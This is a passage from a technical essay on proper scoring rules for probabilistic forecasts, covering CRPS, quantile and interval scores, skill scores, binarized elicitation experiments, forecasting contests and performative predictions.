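CRPS(F, x) = ½E|X − X′| − E|X − x|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average over such draws. The last term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The term before it offsets this by half the average distance between two draws, so forecasters have no reason to hide their uncertainty.

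Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 18 and 22 degrees, and the outcome is 21. The average distance from the forecast to the outcome is 2 degrees, and the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast is also 2. The score is half the second average minus the first, or 1 − 2 = −1. The integral gives the same result, because the squared error is 0.25 at every threshold along the 4 degrees from 18 to 22, and −(0.25 × 4) = −1.

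If someone forecasts a single number, the two draws are always equal and the CRPS is minus the absolute error. The score is therefore in degrees, and the service can use it to compare a forecaster who only says "20 degrees" with one who gives a full distribution. The CRPS can also score a forecast made up of simulated outcomes, as in much of meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel give a recent formula that sorts the simulated values first to avoid comparing every pair.

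Small changes to this form can make it improper. Without the ½E|X − X′| term, the best report is a single number, the median of the forecaster's distribution. Gneiting and Raftery found a similar fault in a criterion statisticians used for choosing between models, which penalizes a forecast for its squared error plus its variance. A forecaster can avoid the variance penalty by claiming to be certain.

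Many other measures of distance can replace the absolute difference and still give proper scores, known as kernel scores. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the CRPS is essentially the only kernel score for a single number that stays the same when the scale's zero point moves and changes in proportion to the units. They also extend Savage's result about symmetric divergences beyond yes-or-no questions. Under mild conditions, a proper rule has a symmetric divergence exactly when it is a kernel score, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the outcome.

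If the answer is several numbers, such as tomorrow's temperatures in ten cities, the *energy score* replaces the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. It is strictly proper, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is relatively insensitive to errors in how the numbers vary together.

### Where the logarithmic score differs

The logarithmic score for a quantity is the logarithm of the forecast's *probability density* at the outcome, meaning the probability per degree very close to it. Probability placed a degree away does not affect the score. Suppose a forecaster reports a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. If the high is 25, her CRPS is −4.4 and her logarithmic score is −13.4. If the high is 30, the scores are −9.4 and −50.9. The CRPS loss grows roughly in proportion to the forecast error, while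 the logarithmic loss grows with its square.

Densities also cause practical problems. A rainfall forecast may give a 60% chance to exactly zero, and probability concentrated at one value has no ordinary density. And if a thermometer records only tenths of a degree, a forecaster can make her logarithmic score as high as she likes by putting a narrow enough spike of density on each tenth, without knowing any more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Scoring the cumulative distribution avoids this problem, and so does treating the possible readings as a fixed list.

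A weakness of the CRPS is that averaging it across different quantities gives more weight to those that are harder to predict. An honest forecaster who reports a normal distribution expects a loss of about 0.56 times its standard deviation. If one town's temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree and another's has 5, the second town adds five times as much to the total loss on average, even when both forecasts give the correct distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2023 paper by David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, who proposed a scaled version of the CRPS to correct this.

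### What improper scores did to pressure forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. The forecasts came from a University of Washington ensemble, a set of five runs of the same weather model, each started from a different weather centre's estimate of current conditions. The data contained 16,015 records, each with five forecasts and the observed pressure.

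The five runs agreed with each other too closely. The root-mean-square error of their average pressure forecast was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13 millibars. Gneiting and Raftery therefore turned each ensemble of runs into a normal distribution centred on its average, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's own. They looked for the r that gave the highest average score. Since the errors were about 1.55 times the spread, a sensible score should be highest, on average, at an r above 1.

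| Score | Best r |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Spherical | 1.84 |
| Quadratic (Brier) | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic | 2.41 |
| Linear | 0.05 |
| Probability | 0.02 |

All four proper scores led to wider forecasts. The linear score, here the density at the outcome, rewarded near-certainty, as it did for yes-or-no questions. So did the probability score, which is the probability given to values within 1 millibar of the outcome. With r = 0.05, a typical ensemble gives a forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars, although the typical error was more than 3 millibars. Other researchers had already used the probability score to assess real ensembles.

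The proper scores give different best values of r because no single r makes all the forecasts right. Strictly proper scores have the same best report only when the true distribution is among the options, and here the options were normal distributions with one common multiplier. The best r was largest under the logarithmic score because in some records the five runs were almost identical. A normal distribution based on such a small spread gives the outcome a tiny density unless r is large. Gneiting and Raftery found the CRPS less sensitive to these extreme cases and recommended it as an alternative.

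### Asking for a quantile

A forecaster may find it hard to specify a whole distribution. The service can instead ask for a *quantile*, the value that the outcome has a given probability of falling at or below. If her 95% quantile for the day's high temperature is 26 degrees, she believes there is a 95% chance that the high will be 26 or less.

The *quantile score* for level α charges her α for each degree by which the outcome is above her report r, and 1 − α for each degree by which it is below:

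S(r, x) = (x − r)(1{x ≤ r} − α).

(The 2005 report has this inequality reversed.) At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each degree her report is too low and 0.05 for each degree it is too high. If she raises her report slightly, her penalty increases by 1 − α per degree when the outcome is below it and decreases by α per degree when the outcome is above it. The expected increase and decrease balance exactly when the probability of an outcome below her report is α, so her best report is the α-quantile.

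A baker faces the same problem. If each missed sale costs him three dollars and each unsold loaf costs one, he should bake enough to meet demand with a probability of 75%. To decide how many loaves to bake, he needs only a forecast of the 75% quantile of demand.

The score is still proper if the same increasing function is applied to both the report and the outcome before taking their difference. In 2005, Gneiting and Raftery did not know whether every proper rule for quantiles had this form. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, report that every strictly proper one does, up to a constant factor and an added term that depends only on the outcome.

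### Asking for a range

A *central 90% interval* runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, leaving a 5% chance on each side. The *interval score* charges for the interval's width and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a central interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, the score is minus

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. With a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 20. If the interval is 10 to 20 and the outcome is 15, the score is −10. If the outcome is 23, the score is −(10 + 20 × 3) = −70.

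The multiplier of 20 makes honest reporting the best strategy. Moving the upper end up by a small amount adds that amount to the loss for certain, and reduces the loss by 20 times as much if the outcome is above the interval. The move is worthwhile as long as the chance of an outcome above the interval is more than 1 in 20, so the forecaster should stop at her 95% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at her 5% quantile. The interval score is 20 times the sum of the two quantile scores. In the example, the loss is 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 for the 5% quantile and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for the 95% quantile, and 20 times their sum is 70.

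A simpler payment, with a fixed bonus for containing the outcome and a charge for width, discourages honest intervals when the forecaster is most uncertain. Suppose the bonus is ten dollars and each degree of width costs one dollar. If she needs 20 degrees to be 90% sure, an honest interval earns her 9 − 20 = −11 dollars on average. She would do better to name a single temperature, which has no width and so costs nothing. Statisticians described this problem as a paradox in the early 1990s, when an absurd interval scored better than a standard one under a loss of this form. Gneiting and Raftery proposed the interval score to fix it.

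The kind of interval the service requests also matters. Many intervals can fit the request "Give me an interval that you think has a 90% chance of containing the outcome", and no scoring rule makes all of them, and only them, the best reports. For example, suppose two beliefs both give exactly 90% to the range from 10 to 20, but one gives 95% to the range from 12 to 25 and the other gives it 85%. Under a rule that did this, 12 to 25 would have a lower expected score than 10 to 20 for both beliefs, and therefore for a belief halfway between them. But the halfway belief gives both ranges exactly 90%, so their expected scores should be equal.

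The *shortest* 90% interval is unique in most cases, but Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no scoring rule can elicit it either. For the central interval, they show that the interval score is essentially the only choice that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of the epidemic in the United States, and several large forecasting competitions have used versions of this score.

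#### The narrowest interval was not the best

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why coverage and width are not enough to judge intervals. They generated a long series of numbers in which the value after X is drawn from a normal distribution with mean X/2 and standard deviation |1 + X/2|, so the uncertainty changes from step to step. They compared three ways to make 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each.

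| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | −9.55 |
| One fixed interval for every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | −16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | −10.64 |

All three methods covered about 95% of outcomes, so a coverage check could not separate them. Choosing the method with the narrowest intervals would have been a mistake, because it saves width by failing to cover the hardest cases. Its intervals are slightly wider than the true ones when the standard deviation is below about 1.1, narrower above that, and a single point once the standard deviation reaches 7.36. The method therefore signals the most certainty when the next value is least predictable, and its misses there can be large. The interval score penalises misses by their size, so the true quantiles came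 first.

(The printed scores appear to be twice what the formula gives. Normal intervals with an average width of 4.00 should score about −4.77. Doubling all the scores would not change the ranking.)

### Comparing forecasters fairly

Average scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. In a city where it rains on 5% of days, someone who forecasts 5% every day has an average Brier score of about −0.05. In a city where it rains on half of days, a skilled forecaster might average −0.15 because the rain there is harder to predict. If forecasters can skip questions, one remedy is to compare each pair of forecasters on the questions that both answered.

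Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, one may lead by luck. Suppose they answer 400 daily questions, with average Brier scores of −0.18 and −0.19. Their scores should be compared question by question, because a surprising day lowers both. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√400 = 0.01, which is as large as the lead, so the results hardly show who is better. Forecast errors on neighbouring days also tend to be alike, in which case 400 days contain less information than 400 unrelated questions. Waghmare and Ziegel list several tests for differences in average score, including a widely used one by the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. They also cite work that justifies comparing averages when conditions change over time.

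#### Why skill scores are improper

Meteorologists often allow for differences in difficulty with the skill score mentioned earlier:

skill = (forecaster's average − reference average) / (perfect average − reference average).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

Because the divisor depends on the outcomes, the report with the best expected score can be far from the forecaster's belief. For a single forecast in a place where it rains on 10% of days, the reference forecast of 10% has a Brier loss of 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's loss by whichever of these applies, so an error on a dry day counts 81 times as much as the same error on a rainy day. If she believes the chance of rain is 50%, her best report is about 1%.

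The distortion is small when there are many forecasts, because each day has little influence on the divisor. If the same forecast is one of 100, and she expects rain on the other days at the usual 10% rate, her best report is about 47%. Gneiting and Raftery reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper, saying the claim rests on unjustified approximations.

A service can keep the comparison with a reference and still use a proper score. It can subtract the reference's score from the forecaster's without dividing, since the reference's score depends only on the outcome. It can also divide by a number that it fixes in advance, such as the reference's average loss over the previous ten years. Among forecasters who answered the same questions, the skill score gives the same ranking as the average score, so publishing it afterwards does no harm if nobody is paid by it. (Prizes for coming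 first cause a separate problem.)

#### Missing and extreme outcomes

Some quantities are still partly unknown when forecasts are scored. A medical study may end while many patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long. Researchers have adapted the CRPS and the Brier score to such data, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that a 2022 paper found two popular versions improper. The same paper showed that a suitable version of the logarithmic score is proper. That version uses the forecast density at the time of death for patients who died, and the forecast probability of surviving to the end of the study for the others.

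Scores are limited in how well they can test forecasts of extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof by Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb that, under weak conditions, a forecast can have the wrong tail (the rate at which the probabilities of ever larger values fall off) and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the correct forecast. Two forecasts of a river's highest level could therefore have nearly the same expected score even though one gives a catastrophic flood a far higher probability. Giving high thresholds more weight makes the score more sensitive to floods above a chosen level, but it can't establish that the forecast is right about floods far beyond any on record.

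## When the forecaster wants something other than a high expected score

Under a strictly proper rule, honest reporting is best for a forecaster who wants the highest expected score and understands how to get it. A forecaster who dislikes risk wants something slightly different, and so does one who stands to gain or lose money depending on what she reports. In a contest, a forecaster may care only about beating the others. Even forecasters who want the highest expected score sometimes misjudge which report earns it.

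### Risk aversion

Suppose the weather service pays one dollar minus the squared difference between report and outcome, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she gets 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't, or 79 cents on average. If she reports 0.65, she gets about 88 cents or 58 cents, and her average falls by only a quarter of a cent. A risk-averse forecaster may accept that loss to bring the two payments closer together.

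How far she shades her report depends on her *utility*, the value she puts on each amount of money. If her utility is the square root of the payment, she picks the report r that maximises

0.7√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3√(1 − r²),

which is about 0.65. With a belief of 0.9 she would report about 0.83. Someone who enjoys risk would exaggerate instead.

These numbers apply if she values the payment on its own. If she applied the same square root to her total wealth and already had 100 dollars, her best report would be 0.6996, because 40 cents more or less would hardly change what another cent is worth to her. Small payments should therefore distort the reports of people who think this way only slightly, but they also give little reason to forecast carefully.

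The service could try to measure the distortion and undo it. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed this in 2009, using each person's reports of probabilities that the experimenter already knows. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009, published in a journal in 2013), Hossain and Okui avoid the need to know anyone's utility by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. They trace this idea to a 1979 paper by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf.

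Under the *binarized scoring rule*, the forecaster reports r and the service waits for the outcome. It then draws a number k at random between 0 and 1, and pays her eight dollars if the squared gap is smaller than k and nothing otherwise. A squared gap of 0.09 is smaller than k 91% of the time, so in general her chance of winning is 1 minus the squared gap. If P is her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

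u(0) + P × (u(8) − u(0)).

The bracket is a positive number that her report can't change, so she does best by making P as large as possible, whatever the shape of her utility. P is 1 minus the expected squared gap, and it is largest when she reports honestly. If her belief is 0.7, she wins with probability 79% by reporting 0.7 and 78.75% by reporting 0.65. Shading her report no longer makes her payment safer, because she can only receive eight dollars or nothing.

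The same method works with other bounded losses. It does not carry over directly to the logarithmic score, because that score's loss can be infinite and an infinite loss cannot be converted into a probability. The forecaster also has to combine her belief about rain with the known odds of the draw to get a single probability of winning.

Early evidence on paying people in lottery chances was mixed. Hossain and Okui cite a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten and two co-authors in which lottery payments did not make people risk neutral and did worse than money. In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, participants who had to report a known probability came closer to it under the binarized rule than under the same rule paid in money. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each participant saw only one of the two rules.

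### Outside stakes

A forecaster may gain from the report itself. Suppose she also advises a company that sells rain insurance, and the company pays her more when her forecasts are high. Each unit of reported probability is worth V dollars to her, and the service pays her B dollars times the Brier score. If p is now her belief and q her report, then apart from a term she can't affect she expects

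Vq − B(q − p)².

Her expected total payoff is largest when she reports q = p + V/(2B). If V is 20 and B is 100, she reports 0.8 instead of her true belief of 0.7. The extra 0.1 earns her two dollars from the company and lowers her expected score by one dollar.

A small misreport barely lowers the forecaster's expected pay, so even a tiny stake moves her report a little. The service can shrink the bias by paying more. With B at 1,000 dollars, she adds only 0.01. If the service knows V, which it usually doesn't, it can cancel the stake by deducting Vq from her pay. It could also subtract 0.1 from her report, but this works only while her belief is below 0.9, since above that she reports 1 whatever she believes.

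A stake in the outcome, such as a bonus that depends only on whether it rains, does not change a risk-neutral forecaster's best report. But a farmer will be poorer after a dry day, so the same prize may be worth more to her then. If it is worth twice as much, and she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, her best report is 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. A service causes the same distortion when it counts one kind of day double, but here the weights come from how much the farmer values the prize.

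The binarized rule does not help with this, as Hossain and Okui acknowledge. They cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit a probability from someone with a stake in the event unless the person asking knows her utility function completely. The practical remedy is to ask people who have no stake. That is easy in a laboratory, where nobody cares which coloured ball comes out of an urn, and hard with experts, who often know about a subject because they work in it. (A forecaster may also be able to change the event itself, which is a separate problem.)

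### Prizes for coming first

Outside laboratories, organisers seldom pay each forecaster according to her score. A single large prize attracts more attention and avoids many small payments. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world events, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studies how such prizes affect forecasts.

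Suppose two people forecast rain, and the one with the better Brier score wins. One forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, and her rival reports 0.7. If she also reports 0.7, they tie and she wins half the time. If she reports 0.71, she scores better than her rival whenever it rains, so she wins with probability 0.7. Reporting 1 would win exactly as often. Exaggerating that much would worsen her expected Brier score, but the contest doesn't deter it because the margin of victory or defeat doesn't matter.

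The incentive is to differ from rivals, not necessarily to be extreme. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three forecasters all report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one moves slightly below 0.5 while the others stay there, that forecaster wins almost half the time, but moving all the way to 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

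Contestants do this in practice. The machine-learning site Kaggle runs a yearly contest to predict American college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organisers got a forecast optimised for winning, and part of his effort went into studying the other entrants instead of basketball.

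#### A lottery instead of a ranking

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports held fixed, each report either always wins, never wins, wins only if the answer is yes, or wins only if the answer is no. Infinitely many reports are possible but only these four results are, so many different reports must have the same chance of winning.

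They therefore choose the winner by lottery. Score every forecaster with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the squared gap. With n forecasters, each one's chance of the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

The forecasters' chances of winning add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the two-person example, an honest 0.7 gives her a 50% chance, 0.71 gives her slightly less, and reporting 1 gives her 45.5%. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either wins the only prize or gets nothing. A more obvious design, in which each forecaster's chance is her share of the total score, fails because the divisor depends on the outcome, as it does in skill scores.

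The drawback of keeping forecasters honest in this way is that the best one often loses. Her chance of winning can never exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants, so in a contest with 100 entrants it is at most 2%. If her score is 0.9 and the others average 0.8, her chance is 1.1%, barely above the 1% she would have in a blind draw. Averaging these chances over many questions doesn't raise the limit.

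For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. But honesty is now guaranteed only if learning about one question would not change anyone's beliefs about another, which rules out, for instance, fifty questions about the same election.

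The lotteries also add a great deal of noise. Suppose one of two forecasters scores 0.02 better on average. She wins each lottery with probability 0.51, and would need about 6,800 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the contest. If both forecasters were honest and the organiser compared their total scores instead, about 270 questions would be enough, assuming that the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question. An organiser with only 50 questions must choose between comparing total scores, which can reward misreporting, and using lotteries, which leave the result close to chance.

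Some of this difficulty would remain even if every forecaster reported truthfully. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) prove that any contest needs a number of questions at least proportional to log(n)/ε² to reliably pick someone within ε of the best of n forecasters. This minimum quadruples when ε is halved and doubles when the number of forecasters is squared.

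Gaming may also do less harm to an organiser who wants a good combined forecast than to one who wants to find the best forecaster. In a 2013 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and two co-authors, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues, who cite the model, reply that there are more accurate ways to combine forecasts than simple averaging, and that these can make use of honest reports.

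### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

The binarized rule spread quickly among experimental economists because it requires few assumptions about people's preferences. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether its incentives lead people to tell the truth.

In each of ten rounds, the researchers told University of Pittsburgh students the chance that the computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, say 8 in 10, so that they would know what the students believed. The students' first task was to report that chance. The binarized rule determined whether they won eight dollars, and the researchers told all the students that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payment. A false report is any answer other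 than the stated chance.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description in words, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

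Students who saw the full incentives gave false reports, whether deliberately or by mistake, about twice as often as those who saw none of the numbers. Their false reports also tended towards 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of the fully informed group's reports were false and shifted towards 50%, compared with 5.8% in the group without numbers.

The numbers shown on the screen may be why. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 80% wins the prize with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. If she reports 70%, these become 91% and 51%. Giving up 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. When the two cases are weighted by their probabilities, the change lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of eight cents. Some students wrote afterwards that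 they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

Danz and colleagues ran further tests to check that the incentives were responsible. One group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In another test, 162 people chose among the pairs of lotteries with no mention of beliefs, and most failed to choose the best pair. Risk aversion does not seem to explain the errors, since people's choices between gambles and sure payments did not predict their false reports. The same was true under the quadratic rule paid in money, where showing the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

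The bias can change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment on gender and competition, asking 142 students how likely they were to come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Among students who did not see the incentives, women put their chances about 15 points lower than men who had performed equally well. The difference was 4 points, and not statistically significant, among students who saw the incentives. The confident reports of men in this second group had moved towards the centre, and a researcher with only this group's data would have found no gap in confidence.

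#### Replies and replications

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This supports the original calculations but adds no new participants. Lehmann's *Replication* (2025), a registered experiment with lottery questions, got eight participants out of a planned 140.

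*Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, a set of slides by Healy and Kagel, presents the main challenge. In their experiments, Ohio State University students answered questions alone and also in pairs who had to agree on an answer by chat, which let the researchers read their reasoning. When 12 of 20 balls were red, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly put the chance of drawing red at 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no incentives. On a coin flip, 84.8% were correct under the binarized rule, compared with 93.7% of those who saw no incentives. In the chats, 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule at some point reported something other than the belief they had stated. Healy and Kagel conclude that people who misreport are mostly confused, not manipulating.

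Their easy questions had true answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little room for a pull towards the centre. The Pittsburgh effect was largest at 20% and 80%, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Healy and Kagel also ran an online study with about 100 people in each of five groups, and concluded that the Pittsburgh results are sensitive to the interface. The Pittsburgh students moved a slider while the chances of winning changed on the screen, whereas Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. According to the slides, this should not be called a failed replication, because too much else differed.

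In another test, they gave 60 students a binarized version of the linear score, under which anyone who thinks red more likely than not should report 100%. Even so, 89.8% of individuals answered 60% to the question about the 20 balls. If people report honestly even under a rule that rewards exaggeration, then honest reports under a proper rule, in any such experiment, are weak evidence that the rule caused the honesty.

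Healy and Kagel recommend a *price list* instead. Each row offers a choice between eight dollars if the event happens and eight dollars with a stated probability, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The participant says where she would switch from the first option to the second, and the experimenter pays out one row at random. If she misreports, she gets the option she likes less on some rows, and she can see this without combining the two kinds of chance. The list is equivalent to Schervish's collection of threshold decisions with one threshold chosen at random. It gives a weaker incentive than the binarized rule, since a given misreport lowers the expected payment by half as much. It is also unclear whether people understand this type of payment better. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a closely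 related method, because participants misunderstood the incentives.

#### Simple instructions and flat pay

The two camps nearly agree on how to present the payment. Healy and Kagel would explain the mechanism in the instructions, keep the numbers off the decision screen and tell people that reporting truthfully maximises their expected earnings. This is close to how the Pittsburgh group that received a description in words was treated. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this approach, because incentives that work only while people don't look at them don't work as the theory says. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

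If showing people the numbers does harm, a researcher might drop the scoring rule and pay everyone the same. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a study in which Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared the binarized rule and another complex method with simply asking people online. The complex methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. The Pittsburgh results do not settle whether incentives are needed, because even the students who saw no numbers knew that accuracy improved their chance of eight dollars. Healy and Kagel associate unpaid questions with noisier answers and more reports of exactly 50%, and earlier experiments disagree on whether the quadratic rule beats no incentive at all. Flat pay seems easiest to defend when people already know their answer and have no reason to hide it, because it gives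 them no reason to make the effort of working one out.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If a study only needs to know whether someone thinks an event is more than 30% likely, it can let her choose between a prize if the event happens and a 30% chance of the same prize, which amounts to a single row of the price list. If she believes the event is 50% likely, picking the wrong option lowers her chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 30% instead of 50% would lower it by only 4 points.

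## When the forecast changes the outcome or the decision

Under a strictly proper rule, honesty is the best strategy only if the report has no effect on the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy stated in 1956 the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. This assumption is safe for rain but less safe for traffic, share prices or epidemics, because drivers, investors and governments act on the forecasts. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it affects what it predicts.

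### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Suppose a website publishes a forecaster's probability that a fundraising campaign will reach its target. Donors prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast raises the chance of success. Suppose that if the forecaster reports q, the campaign succeeds with probability f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. A report of 0% gives it a 30% chance, and a report of 100% gives it an 80% chance. The only honest report is 60%, because q = 0.3 + 0.5q only when q = 0.6. A report that matches the probability it produces is called a *fixed point* of f.

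Her expected Brier score has the usual form, with f(q) in place of a fixed belief:

−f(q)(1 − f(q)) − (q − f(q))².

The first term is the loss from the campaign's own uncertainty, and the second is the loss from misreporting. When the forecast has no influence, she can change only the second. Here she can change both. The first loss is 0.21 + 0.2q − 0.25q² and the second is 0.09 − 0.3q + 0.25q². The squares cancel when she adds them, so her expected score is

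−0.30 + 0.1q.

Her expected score keeps rising until q = 1. An honest report of 60% has an expected score of −0.24, while a report of 100% has an expected score of −0.20, even though the campaign then has only an 80% chance of success. The exaggeration adds a loss of 0.04 from inaccuracy, but it reduces the loss from uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16.

| Report | Resulting chance of success | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
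|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 82% | 71% | −0.218 | −0.638 |
| 90% | 75% | −0.210 | −0.655 |
| 100% | 80% | −0.200 | minus infinity |

The logarithmic score stops her from claiming certainty, but her best report is still about 82%, which overstates the campaign's chance by 11 percentage points.

#### How large the error can be

Changing to another strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. An honest forecaster's expected score is the convex curve G, so she expects a higher score at some probabilities than at others even when she reports them truthfully. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper rule there is some f with exactly one fixed point where the best report is not that fixed point. They also show that if f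 is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

For a yes-or-no question, the tangent construction gives the size of the error. A forecaster who reports q has an expected score of G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q). At her best report, unless it is 0 or 1, this expression has a slope of zero, so

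q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The left side is how much she overstates the probability. On the right, f′(q) is the strength of her influence, and G′(q)/G″(q) depends only on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score that ratio is q − ½, so the error is at most half the size of f′(q). Under the logarithmic score the ratio is at most about 0.22 in size. (If her best report is 0 or 1, the error may be smaller than the formula gives, but not larger.) When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as a warning can, f′(q) is negative and she understates the probability of likely events instead.

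Small influence therefore causes small errors. If moving the report from 0% to 100% steadily raises the event's probability by a total of one percentage point, the Brier error is at most half a point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of answers. They also bound the distance from the report to the fixed point, which can be larger than the error. If the slope of f is at most L, and L is less than 1, this distance is at most the bound on the error divided by 1 − L. In the fundraising example, the error is 20 points and its bound is 25, while the distance to the fixed point is 40 points and its bound is 50.

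The formula also implies that a rule with a small G′/G″ would reduce the error. If G(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the fundraising forecaster would report 62% for a campaign with a 61% chance. But the same misreport would then cost her about 150 times as much at a belief of 70% as at 60%, and a client could hardly pay on that scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more answers, no proper rule can make the error as small as the client likes.

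The simulations used five possible answers, randomly generated influence for the forecaster, and the Brier score. Over 948 cases, the average distance between the best report and the probabilities that resulted from it was 0.10. An error of that size is equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one answer to another.

#### Several honest reports, or none

A performative question can have more than one honest answer. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. Under the Brier score, the 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected score of −0.09, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, which leaves the bank safer.

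When a forecast changes the outcome, there may be no honest answer. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents the cases and its absence always leads to them. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast can match the probability that results from it.

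If an honest answer exists, Boeken and colleagues propose charging the forecaster only for the divergence, the part of the loss that comes from misreporting. The client needs at least two independent outcomes that arose under the same forecast. It takes the squared gap between the report and the observed frequency, then subtracts

frequency × (1 − frequency)/(number of outcomes − 1)

to remove the part due to chance. In the fundraising example, the average charge would be 0 for a report of 60% and 0.04 for a report of 100%. The forecaster also gains nothing by choosing one fixed point over another, because the average charge is zero at all of them. But the client cannot use this method for a single election or a single bank.

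### Forecasts that choose an option

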